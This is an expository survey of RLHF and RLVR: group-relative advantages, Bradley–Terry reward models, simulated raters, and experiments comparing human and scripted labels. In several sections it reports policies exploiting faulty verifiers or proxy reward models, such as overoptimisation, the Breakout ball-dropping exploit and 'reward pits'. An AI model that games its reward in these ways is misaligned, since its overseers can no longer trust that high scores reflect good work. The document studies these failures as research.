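# From exact rewards to human judgement: what carries over to noisy and conflicting feedback

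## Rewards with one correct answer and rewards based on human judgement

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. The model being trained is called the policy. For each input, it assigns a probability to every answer it could give, and training shifts those probabilities.

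In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program, called a verifier, that checks the answer to a task such as a sum or a programming exercise. When someone asks for advice, there is nothing to check the answer against, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a second model to those choices, and train the policy on that model's scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of the controlled evidence about faulty rewards comes from sums and code, but much of what people ask of an assistant is more like a request for advice, and it is unclear how far the evidence applies to those requests.

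### A sum, scored by a program

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on questions such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637. For each question, the policy writes four answers with their working, which differ because it samples its words at random. The verifier extracts the final number from each answer and returns 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. If two answers end in 79.637 and two end in other numbers, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

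A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy question every answer earns it. The usual remedy is to compare each answer with the others written for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Egashira's team used a close variant. Each answer receives an advantage *A*, which is its reward *r* minus the group's mean reward *m*, divided by the group's standard deviation *s*:

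$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct answers get +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. (Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation gets ±0.87, which changes only the scale.) The training step ends with an update that raises the probability of the word fragments in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

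If only one of the four answers is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

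The policy trains on whatever reward the verifier returns, and no person reads its working. That reward may differ from the true reward, which is the score the experimenter regards as correct. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters will reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2" (Gupta and Joshi). The key itself can also be wrong, which *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists as a separate source of error alongside the faulty checker. An exact-reward task is one with neither error, so the verifier's reward always equals the true reward. This is an idealisation, though short sums come very close to it.

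### A piece of advice, compared by people

In one example from the preference data that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person.

There is no answer key here. People can still compare the two drafts, but they cannot do it millions of times, and a policy in training needs a score for every draft it writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem for simulated robots and Atari games. While the policy acted and trained to maximise a predicted reward, people watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better clip in each pair. At the same time, a neural network learned from their choices to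 predict the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. For a language model, people compare drafts instead of clips, and the network is called the reward model.

To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers draft A to draft B depends only on the difference between their scores:

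$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the long necklace reply scores 1.2 and the short one 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so 73 raters in 100 should pick the long reply. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting starts with the raters' choices and finds the scores. If 73 of 100 raters chose the long reply, the difference that makes their choices most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. A reward model's score therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike a verifier's 1, which means the answer matched the key.

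In practice, most pairs get only a handful of judgements. Developers fit one network to many thousands of pairs and rely on it to learn which features preferred texts tend to have. The network can then use those features to score a draft that no one has compared with another.

Once the reward model is in place, the policy writes new drafts and the step proceeds much as before. If four drafts score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The same optimiser can use either kind of reward, and *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to compare the two. The one addition in standard RLHF is a penalty that grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Without it, the policy may drift to kinds of text where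 the reward model's scores are unreliable.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, represent the learned reward and the true utility as separate functions. Only the learned one is ever available. For the sum, a person with a calculator could recover the true reward in seconds, but for the necklace, the true reward is how good the advice really is, which no instrument can measure.

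### Errors, disagreement and the missing answer key

Replacing the program with people changes three things, which writers on the subject often don't distinguish. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, classes both raters' mistakes and disagreements between raters as label noise. That category is too broad for working out what carries over from exact rewards to human judgement.

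People make errors because they misread, click the wrong button or get tired. The clearest demonstration comes from outside reinforcement learning. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, with a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, with the names removed. One pair began with a statement that newspaper preprints might be priced as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, followed by the claim that they can cost as much as five dollars. One annotator had marked the claim as following from the statement, but rejected that label on the second look, as did the other three. The study defines an error as a label that nobody who gave it still accepts. The annotators still accepted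 1,712 of their own 1,933 reasons, or 89%. The test is lenient, since it misses a mistake that an annotator makes twice. The annotators also accepted fewer of one another's reasons than of their own.

The necklace example shows disagreement. A reader who wants a quick pointer will choose the short reply, and one who wants a checklist will choose the long one. Neither has made a mistake, and both would make the same choice a month later. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the comparisons in one data set and 24% in another. Among the cases they read by hand, length played a part in 38% and 44% respectively. Mistakes in the replies, which one rater may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%.

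Many requests also have no answer key, even when raters agree. One example is "Write a metaphor about time", which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected from real conversations with a chatbot for *Artificial Hivemind*. If every rater preferred the same metaphor out of ten, there would be no error or disagreement, but there would still be nothing to check an eleventh against, because a metaphor unlike any of the ten might be better than all of them. Jiang's team had a language model sort short English queries by whether they allow one valid response or several, and it classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. The exact ratio depends on how the model interpreted "several", but many queries would still be open-ended after a generous correction.

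Each of the three can occur without the others. The checker that rejects "0.5" makes an error on a question with one correct answer and no raters. The sentence-pair task allows only three labels, but the pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average after Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed those that annotators had withdrawn. (They drew the pairs from a collection chosen for its ambiguity, so the average is higher than ordinary labelling would give.) The metaphor has no answer key even if the raters agree.

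Rater error and real disagreement also need different treatment. Extra raters help to outvote a careless one. But if 27% of people really do want the short reply, a thousand raters will split about 730 to 270, the same proportion as 73 to 27 among a hundred. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish these cases. A score difference of 1 fits both a population in which everyone mildly favours the long reply but choices vary, and a population of two camps that are each quite certain. Some researchers do include errors in the formula. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps any predicted preference at 95%, however large the gap in scores. This accounts for careless answers but not for a second camp.

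### What it could mean for something to carry over

One sense of "carrying over" is that a finding in one setting also holds in the other. Egashira and colleagues report that moderate random errors in the verifier slow training on sums but hardly change final performance. To test whether the same holds for a reward model fitted to comparisons in which raters made random mistakes, someone would have to introduce the same kind of error in both settings and compare the training curves. Gupta and Joshi ask a version of this question, namely how findings about verifiers extend to rewards without a trusted answer key, such as a language model's verdicts against a list of criteria. Theirs is the largest synthesis available, but it mostly excludes reward models fitted to human preferences, which are what RLHF proper uses.

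Results from RLVR may not carry over to RLHF because, according to Liu and colleagues, the two have different main difficulties. In RLHF, the main difficulty is estimating a hidden reward from noisy choices, while in RLVR it is sampling correct answers often enough to learn from them.

The other sense concerns whether skills carry over, for example whether a model trained only on mathematics problems with a verifier gets better at giving advice about necklaces. Yin and colleagues study this question in both directions. An ordinary RLVR model and an ordinary RLHF model differ in both their training prompts and their kind of reward, so either could explain a difference between them. Yin and colleagues therefore vary prompts and reward separately, while holding the optimiser and the number of prompts fixed.

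A claim that RLVR "generalises" can mean that the model's skills transfer to other tasks, or that findings about RLVR also hold for RLHF. Either can be true without the other. Training on sums might improve a model's advice even though an error rate that is harmless for sums ruins a reward model. Or every finding about errors might hold in RLHF even though the training improves only the model's arithmetic. Evidence about one sense therefore doesn't support the other, and the claim is of little use unless the author makes clear which is meant.

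### Why experimenters start from sums

Researchers interested in human judgement run experiments on arithmetic chiefly because they know the true reward there. For every run, Egashira's team could plot both the reward that their deliberately faulty verifier gave and the reward that a perfect verifier would have given. When the first curve rises and the second falls, the policy is exploiting the fault. For necklace advice, only the first curve exists. Christiano and colleagues started from human feedback and, in some runs, replaced the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, which let them measure how much reward the policy collected. Scripted raters of this kind have since become a standard tool.

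A program can also score an answer immediately and at almost no cost, with no second model to run, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes. Egashira's runs score 256 answers at every step. The four annotators in the sentence-pair study each spent about 26 hours on labels and another 15 on second judgements, roughly 164 hours in all for 500 items. Studying error rates may take dozens of runs, and few groups could pay people to label new answers for each run.

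When a task has one correct answer, the experimenter can also control the errors in the reward. Egashira and colleagues could flip 20% of the rewards at random in one run and 50% in another, or make the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word, without changing anything else. With human labels, nobody sets the error rate, and it is usually unknown.

These advantages do not apply equally to the three differences. Experimenters can easily add errors to the feedback on an arithmetic problem. Disagreement does not arise naturally there, so they have to simulate raters who differ, and the results are only as good as the simulation. The method cannot reproduce the lack of an answer key, because the experimenters know the true reward.

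## How experiments simulate human raters

A simulated rater is a program that uses the true reward to produce the kind of label a person might give. The learner is trained only on the labels, and the experimenter uses the true reward to measure the trained policy's performance. Christiano and colleagues' scripted rater never made a mistake. People are less reliable, so later researchers have added errors to the script or replaced it with a large reward model. On exact-reward tasks, they have added errors to the verifier instead.

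### A scripted rater with adjustable faults

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for algorithms that learn from comparisons. It has four tasks: in two a simulated robot learns to walk, and in two a robot arm learns to handle objects. Each task supplies a true reward at every time step. The rater is a short program that compares two clips of 25 or 50 steps:

1. Add up the reward in each clip. If even the better total falls below a skip threshold, discard the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.
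2. If the totals differ by less than an equality threshold, record a tie.
3. Otherwise, draw a preference at random, using the probability below.
4. With probability ε, reverse that preference.

The probability in step 3 is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_A - G_B)}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t* and *H* is the number of steps in the clip. The constant β stands for the rater's rationality. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the rater picks the higher total ever more reliably. The constant γ stands for short-sightedness, since any value below 1 shrinks the weight of the earlier steps. With β = 1 and γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model applied to the clips' total rewards.

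Suppose clip A has a reward of 3 and clip B has a reward of 2. With β = 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time, the same rate as in the example of the two necklace replies. If 10% of the rater's choices are then flipped by mistake, A gets the label 68.5% of the time. This is the chance that the rater picks A and the choice is not flipped (0.731 × 0.9) plus the chance that the rater picks B and the choice is flipped (0.269 × 0.1).

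If every reward is multiplied by ten, the best behaviour is still the best, but the clips earn 30 and 20, and the noisy rater picks the worse clip only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The 10% mistake rate does not change. So the amount of noise at β = 1 depends on the units of the reward. Lee and colleagues dealt with this problem for the two thresholds by setting them at a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length. (If it earns 400 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 20 on average and the threshold is 2.) But they left β at 1 on every task, so their noisy rater may be much noisier on one task than on another.

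The benchmark's six raters each differ from a faultless one, the Oracle, in at most one respect.

| Rater | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β unlimited, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses by chance, and errs most when the totals are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time, however large the gap |
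| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Records close pairs as ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of the clip |

The Myopic rater can reverse the Oracle's preference. Suppose two clips each last 50 steps. Clip A earns 1 at each of its first 25 steps and nothing afterwards, while clip B earns nothing for its first 25 steps and 0.8 at each of its last 25. The totals are 25 and 20, so the Oracle picks A. With γ = 0.9, the Myopic rater gives the last step a weight of 1, the step before it 0.9, and the first step about 0.006. The weighted totals are 0.67 for A and 7.43 for B, so the Myopic rater always picks B.

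Lee and colleagues used these raters to test two algorithms, an updated version of Christiano's method and PEBBLE, which reuses old experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters, whose labels are never wrong, and often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged walking task, Skip and Equal were more useful than the Oracle, perhaps because the Oracle has to choose between near-equal clips, which teaches the reward model a difference that hardly exists. Christiano's allowance for careless raters barely helped when Lee's team tried it with PEBBLE and the Mistake rater on one walking task.

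In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reused the Mistake rater with adjustable error rates, including runs at 30%, to test a filter for bad labels. The filter drops labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that conflict most. They chose this rater because it had done so much damage in Lee's tests, and they expected a filter that handled the hardest case to work on milder ones. I think that reasoning is shaky, because the most damaging mistakes aren't necessarily the hardest to detect. Random mistakes stand out against the pattern in the other labels, but the filter would tend to keep a mistake that raters make consistently, because it becomes part of that pattern.

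All six raters apply one fixed reward in the same way throughout training, so their labels show no effects of fatigue or of disagreement between raters. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lists further differences between scripted and human labels. A script can give exact numerical scores, while people find it easier to compare, and a script can label everything, while people have time for only a fraction. Researchers most often simulate a third difference, noise, which is also the easiest to add.

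### A hidden reward model in place of people

A script needs a formula for the true reward, and no such formula exists for the quality of a written answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and had been trained on human comparisons in earlier work at OpenAI. For the experiment, they defined the true reward as this model's score.

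The procedure follows RLHF, but the gold model replaces the human raters. A policy writes pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on those labels. The experimenters then optimise the policy against the proxy while tracking the gold score, which the policy never receives. Gao's team made 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

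They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, with no training of the policy at all. The other way was reinforcement learning. To put the amount of optimisation on one axis, they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting policy's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). This is the average, over the answers the optimised policy gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For best-of-*n* it has a simple form, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL, the gold score followed these curves:

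$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficient *a* sets the early gain and *b* the later loss, and their fitted values differ between the two methods. With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, choosing from 6 answers gives *d* = 0.98 and a gold score of 0.79. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* = *a*/(2*b*) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers lowers it to 1.16, although the proxy score is higher than before. This is over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall. Gao's team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the start, where its slope is infinite.

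Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies predicted the labels hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance from the starting policy. Penalising KL did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

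The labels in this experiment had no errors relative to the gold model. The proxy still went wrong, because it had limited data and limited capacity to reproduce the gold model's scores. Gao and colleagues also show why simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score equals the gold score plus an independent, normally distributed error, then each unit of proxy gain brings an expected gold gain of

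$$\frac{\text{variance of gold}}{\text{variance of gold} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the error has half the variance of the gold score, the gold score rises two thirds as much as the proxy score, so a proxy gain of 3 brings a gold gain of 2. Under this model, the gold score never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao's team attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy trained on. For example, a proxy may score longer answers higher because longer answers were better in its training data, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data.

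Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with openly available models and added label noise. Their gold model, which the AlpacaFarm project had fitted to human preferences, had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. In half of the conditions, they reversed 25% of the labels because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

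If two annotators each err independently with probability ε, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). An error rate of 25% therefore gives 62.5% agreement, and agreement of 60–75% corresponds to error rates of roughly 28% down to 15%, so 25% is towards the high end of the range. This calculation assumes that every disagreement is a mistake. If some annotators disagree because they want a shorter answer, flipping labels at random is the wrong simulation, whatever the flip rate.

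Coste and colleagues used the design to test whether training five proxies, and scoring cautiously where they differ, prevents over-optimisation. Under best-of-*n*, taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for their spread, removed over-optimisation with and without label noise. Averaging the scores did not remove it when the labels were noisy. Compared with single proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious scores removed over-optimisation when combined with a small KL penalty. A KL penalty alone had to be twenty times larger to have the same effect, and it reduced performance considerably.

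Neither study gave a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers and carries no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2*M*. The expected best of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. Together with a limit *K* on the KL, this gives an upper bound on the gain:

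$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound implies that the KL worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons raises it by only about 0.69.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A constant plus a multiple of √(ln *M*) fitted the peak gain very closely. That term rises by only 40% as the data increases five-hundredfold. For the smallest proxy, a fit with ln *M* did just as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They also ran the two smaller proxies with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fit was looser, but gains still grew with data in roughly the same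 way, though this does not show that the noise did no harm. They tested only selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed pool, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

A gold model defines a true reward for open-ended text, which no script can do, but it doesn't capture the gap between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since raters may choose an answer that merely looks right, and a gold model trained on those choices scores such answers as if they were right. Proxies may also resemble a gold model more than they resemble people. If so, the experiments understate the problem.

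### Adding errors to an exact verifier

The simulation can be even simpler on an exact-reward task. The verifier computes the correct reward, a second rule either keeps or changes it, and the policy trains on the result. Egashira and colleagues used this setup in their runs on sums.

For the second rule, the experimenter can set different rates for false positives and false negatives. The errors can be independent of the answer's content, and so random, or depend on some feature of it, and so be systematic. The experimenter can also draw errors anew each time an answer is scored or fix them for each question, as a wrong answer key does. Two experiments with "20% noise" may therefore involve very different kinds of error.

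The effect of even a fixed noise rule changes during training. Suppose the rule flips 20% of rewards at random. When the policy gets 10 of 100 answers right, the verifier rewards 8 of those and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so most rewards go to wrong answers. Once the policy gets 90 right, the verifier rewards 72 right answers and 2 wrong ones.

An error in one answer's reward also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group. In the earlier example of four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages were +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If the verifier wrongly rewards the third answer, the mean becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. All three rewarded answers now get +0.58, so the two correct ones lose almost half their reinforcement, and the fourth answer gets −1.73.

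This method gives the tightest control of the three, since the questions, the true rewards and the optimiser all stay the same while the error changes. But it has no reward model, so the errors reach the policy directly. In RLHF they first pass through a reward model fitted to many labels, which can average out random errors but can also spread systematic ones to drafts that no rater has seen. An error rate measured on a verifier's rewards therefore has no direct equivalent in a set of comparisons.

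### When the labels come from the learner's own assumption

The most common objection to simulated raters is that they are circular. The usual reward model assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If the experimenter also generates the labels from that formula, success shows only that the learner can recover a reward when its assumption about the rater is true. It doesn't show whether the assumption is true of people, which was the question. The noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues fit this description, as does the Stoc rater. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their learner assumes a Bradley–Terry rater and could therefore make poor inferences about other kinds.

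Their own results complicate the objection a little, because the algorithms often did poorly with Stoc, which uses the same choice formula as the learner, and did well with the Oracle, which never chooses at random. With at most 2,000 comparisons on the walking tasks, accurate labels apparently mattered more than a correct model of the rater.

The more worrying similarity is that nearly all these raters pick the better option more than half the time on any pair where they express a preference. Stoc and Mistake do this, and so do Coste's labels, which favour the better answer 75% of the time. More labels will therefore reveal the right order, whichever formula generated them. Of the raters above, only Myopic can consistently prefer the worse clip. A person who is taken in by a confident tone does the same, and collecting more of that person's labels only makes the wrong preference look more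 certain.

Early and colleagues show what can happen when a rater does not judge in the way the learner assumes. Standard reward models score each step separately and add up the scores. In one of the paper's toy problems, each step turns a hidden dial up or down and supplies a number, and the reward is that number multiplied by the dial's position. A step's value therefore depends on everything before it. The standard model's mean squared error in predicting total reward was 5.49, against 0.12 for a model with a memory. The labels were exact, so noise did not cause the difference. A person's rating of a clip may well depend on more than the sum of separate step scores too, since psychologists find that people judge an experience largely by its peak and its end.

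Gold reward models are harder to criticize as circular, because no short formula describes their preferences. A related weakness is that a gold model and its proxies may share errors, which comparing them cannot reveal. Gao's gold model and proxies all used the same architecture and started from the same family of pretrained models, which makes shared errors more likely. Aouad's gold model and proxies came from different families, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

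### How wrong an inferred reward can be

Some wrong assumptions about the rater matter more than others. If a rater chooses with β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner will infer score differences twice their true size but will still rank the answers correctly. If the rater is Myopic and the learner assumes γ = 1, the learner in the two-clip example will wrongly conclude that B's behaviour earns more in total than A's, and a policy trained on that reward will pursue the wrong behaviour.

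Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They studied demonstrations, where the learner infers what someone wants from their actions, so their results apply to comparisons only by analogy. The learner's model gives the probability of each action under every possible reward, and the learner picks the reward that makes the observed actions most likely.

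Their first, discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. In one of their examples, a person follows the model exactly unless their taste is extreme, in which case they become a billion times more likely to choose from one tiny range of actions. The range can be so narrow that the model is still almost perfect. But if the one action the learner observes lies inside that range, extreme taste is by far the best explanation, and a learner using the slightly wrong model will miss it.

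Such a person is contrived, because the strange behaviour has to fall exactly on the observed actions. The second result rules out cases like this by assuming that the probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action likelier again. The expected error then obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

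where θ* is the true reward's parameters, θ̃ is the inferred ones, *D* is the average KL between the person's behaviour and the model, and *c* measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. With *c* = 4 and *D* = 0.1, the bound is 0.05, and halving *D* halves it. Better models of people then guarantee a smaller bound on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Many of the players misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the learner's model moved from ideal play towards how these people played, the error in the inferred reward shrank, and there was no sign of the catastrophic case.

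This is only partly reassuring for RLHF. In each of these experiments the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A neural reward model has millions or billions of parameters, and its likelihood is not log-concave in them, so the bound doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues found that the log-concavity assumption can fail even in a simple navigation problem. They also set aside the question of whose reward to learn when people want different things.

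Simulated raters do not need to be realistic to be useful. Lee and colleagues changed one fault at a time to isolate its effect, and they concede that no single one of their raters may match a real person. With human labels, nobody could tell whether an algorithm failed because of carelessness, short-sightedness or too few comparisons. Failure with a simulated rater is stronger evidence than success. If an algorithm breaks down when 10% of labels are wrong at random, there is little reason to trust it with people, who make random mistakes and other kinds too. Success with the same rater shows only that the algorithm can handle the fault that the experimenter included.

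Testing faults separately also misses how they combine. In the two-clip example, the Myopic rater always picks the worse clip. If that rater also has a 10% mistake rate, one label in ten is right, so mistakes that would do harm on their own slightly improve the labels.

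## Simulated raters compared with real people

Researchers test how well a simulated rater stands in for a person by training the same learner on labels from each and comparing the resulting policies by the true reward. This comparison slightly favours the simulated rater, because its labels come from that same reward. A person may prefer something a little different, such as a robot that walks without stumbling, and a policy that learns this preference perfectly can still score lower. A lower score with human labels can therefore mean that people made mistakes or that they had a different aim.

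### Early results from games and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with scripted ones on eight simulated robot tasks. The learner received either 700 comparisons from contractors or 350, 700 or 1,400 from a script that made no errors. The contractors worked from a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, with one exception. On a task with a four-legged robot, human labels did much better than scripted ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this hand-written bonus helped less.

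Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games. In most games, training on their labels worked about as well as training on 5,500 scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 3,300. Human labels worked better than scripted ones in Enduro, a racing game in which a random policy seldom overtakes anyone, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano's team suspected that the clips, which lasted one to two seconds, were too confusing to judge. The evidence is thin, since each human result comes from a single run and each scripted result is an average of three or five. The contractors also worked at an uneven pace, which bunched their labels at certain stages of training, so some of the difference may come from scheduling rather than judgement.

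A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues looked for the causes in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their policy first imitated an expert player and then learned from 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Across nine games, contractors' labels gave better results than scripted ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Results were similar in the other five games, including Qbert, where the expert's demonstrations made a large difference. Using human labels therefore did not make the earlier failure at Qbert unavoidable.

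The contractors made mistakes on 5–10% of comparisons. When Ibarz's team added mistakes to the scripted labels at similar rates, performance barely dropped in most games but dropped sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore explain part of the loss from using human labels in that game, but probably little of it in Breakout and Pong. In those two games, the contractors valued hitting the ball more than scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the policy became passive.

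The contractors had been instructed to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they tried to coach the agent anyway, for example by favouring clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the policy repeats a movement that people once approved of without making progress. The same kind of coaching had helped in Enduro, where getting closer to the next car usually leads to passing it.

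Human raters were also at a disadvantage because their labels arrived only about every six hours, or once every twelve rounds of training, while the script labelled new clips after every round. The reward model trained on human labels was therefore slower to learn about the policy's newest behaviour.

### Later results from recorded behaviour

Most of the later robot studies work offline. People compare clips from a fixed set of recordings, the reward model scores all the recordings, and the policy trains on the scored recordings without acting. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) did this for robots that cross mazes, walk or hop, and move objects. The researchers themselves labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per data set. They tested a standard reward model that scores each step separately, a model with a memory, and their own Preference Transformer,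 which also learns how much weight to give each moment.

| Tasks | Labels | Step by step | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Mazes | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Moving objects | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

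For mazes and walking, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For moving objects, the figures are success rates in per cent. The two older models scored lower throughout with human labels than with scripted ones, while Preference Transformer's scores fell only a little or rose. On walking and hopping, the ranking also changed. Someone who tested only with scripted labels would have chosen the model with a memory, which was well behind with human labels.

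Kim and colleagues also found that they often disagreed with the script about which clip was better, and warned that scripted tests can mislead. In one pair of maze clips, the script rated the robot that was closer to the goal higher, although it had flipped onto its back. The researchers preferred the other robot. Their instructions said to mark down a fallen robot even if it was nearer the goal, so this kind of disagreement comes from a different criterion, not careless labelling.

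The change in ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one of the four walking and hopping data sets. On that data set, Preference Transformer scored 39 with scripted labels, with a standard deviation of 29 across eight runs. Without it, Preference Transformer would lead the model with a memory by 94 to 85 with scripted labels and by 89 to 82 with human labels. The drop in the older models' scores on the mazes is less affected by this problem, though those scores also vary a lot between runs.

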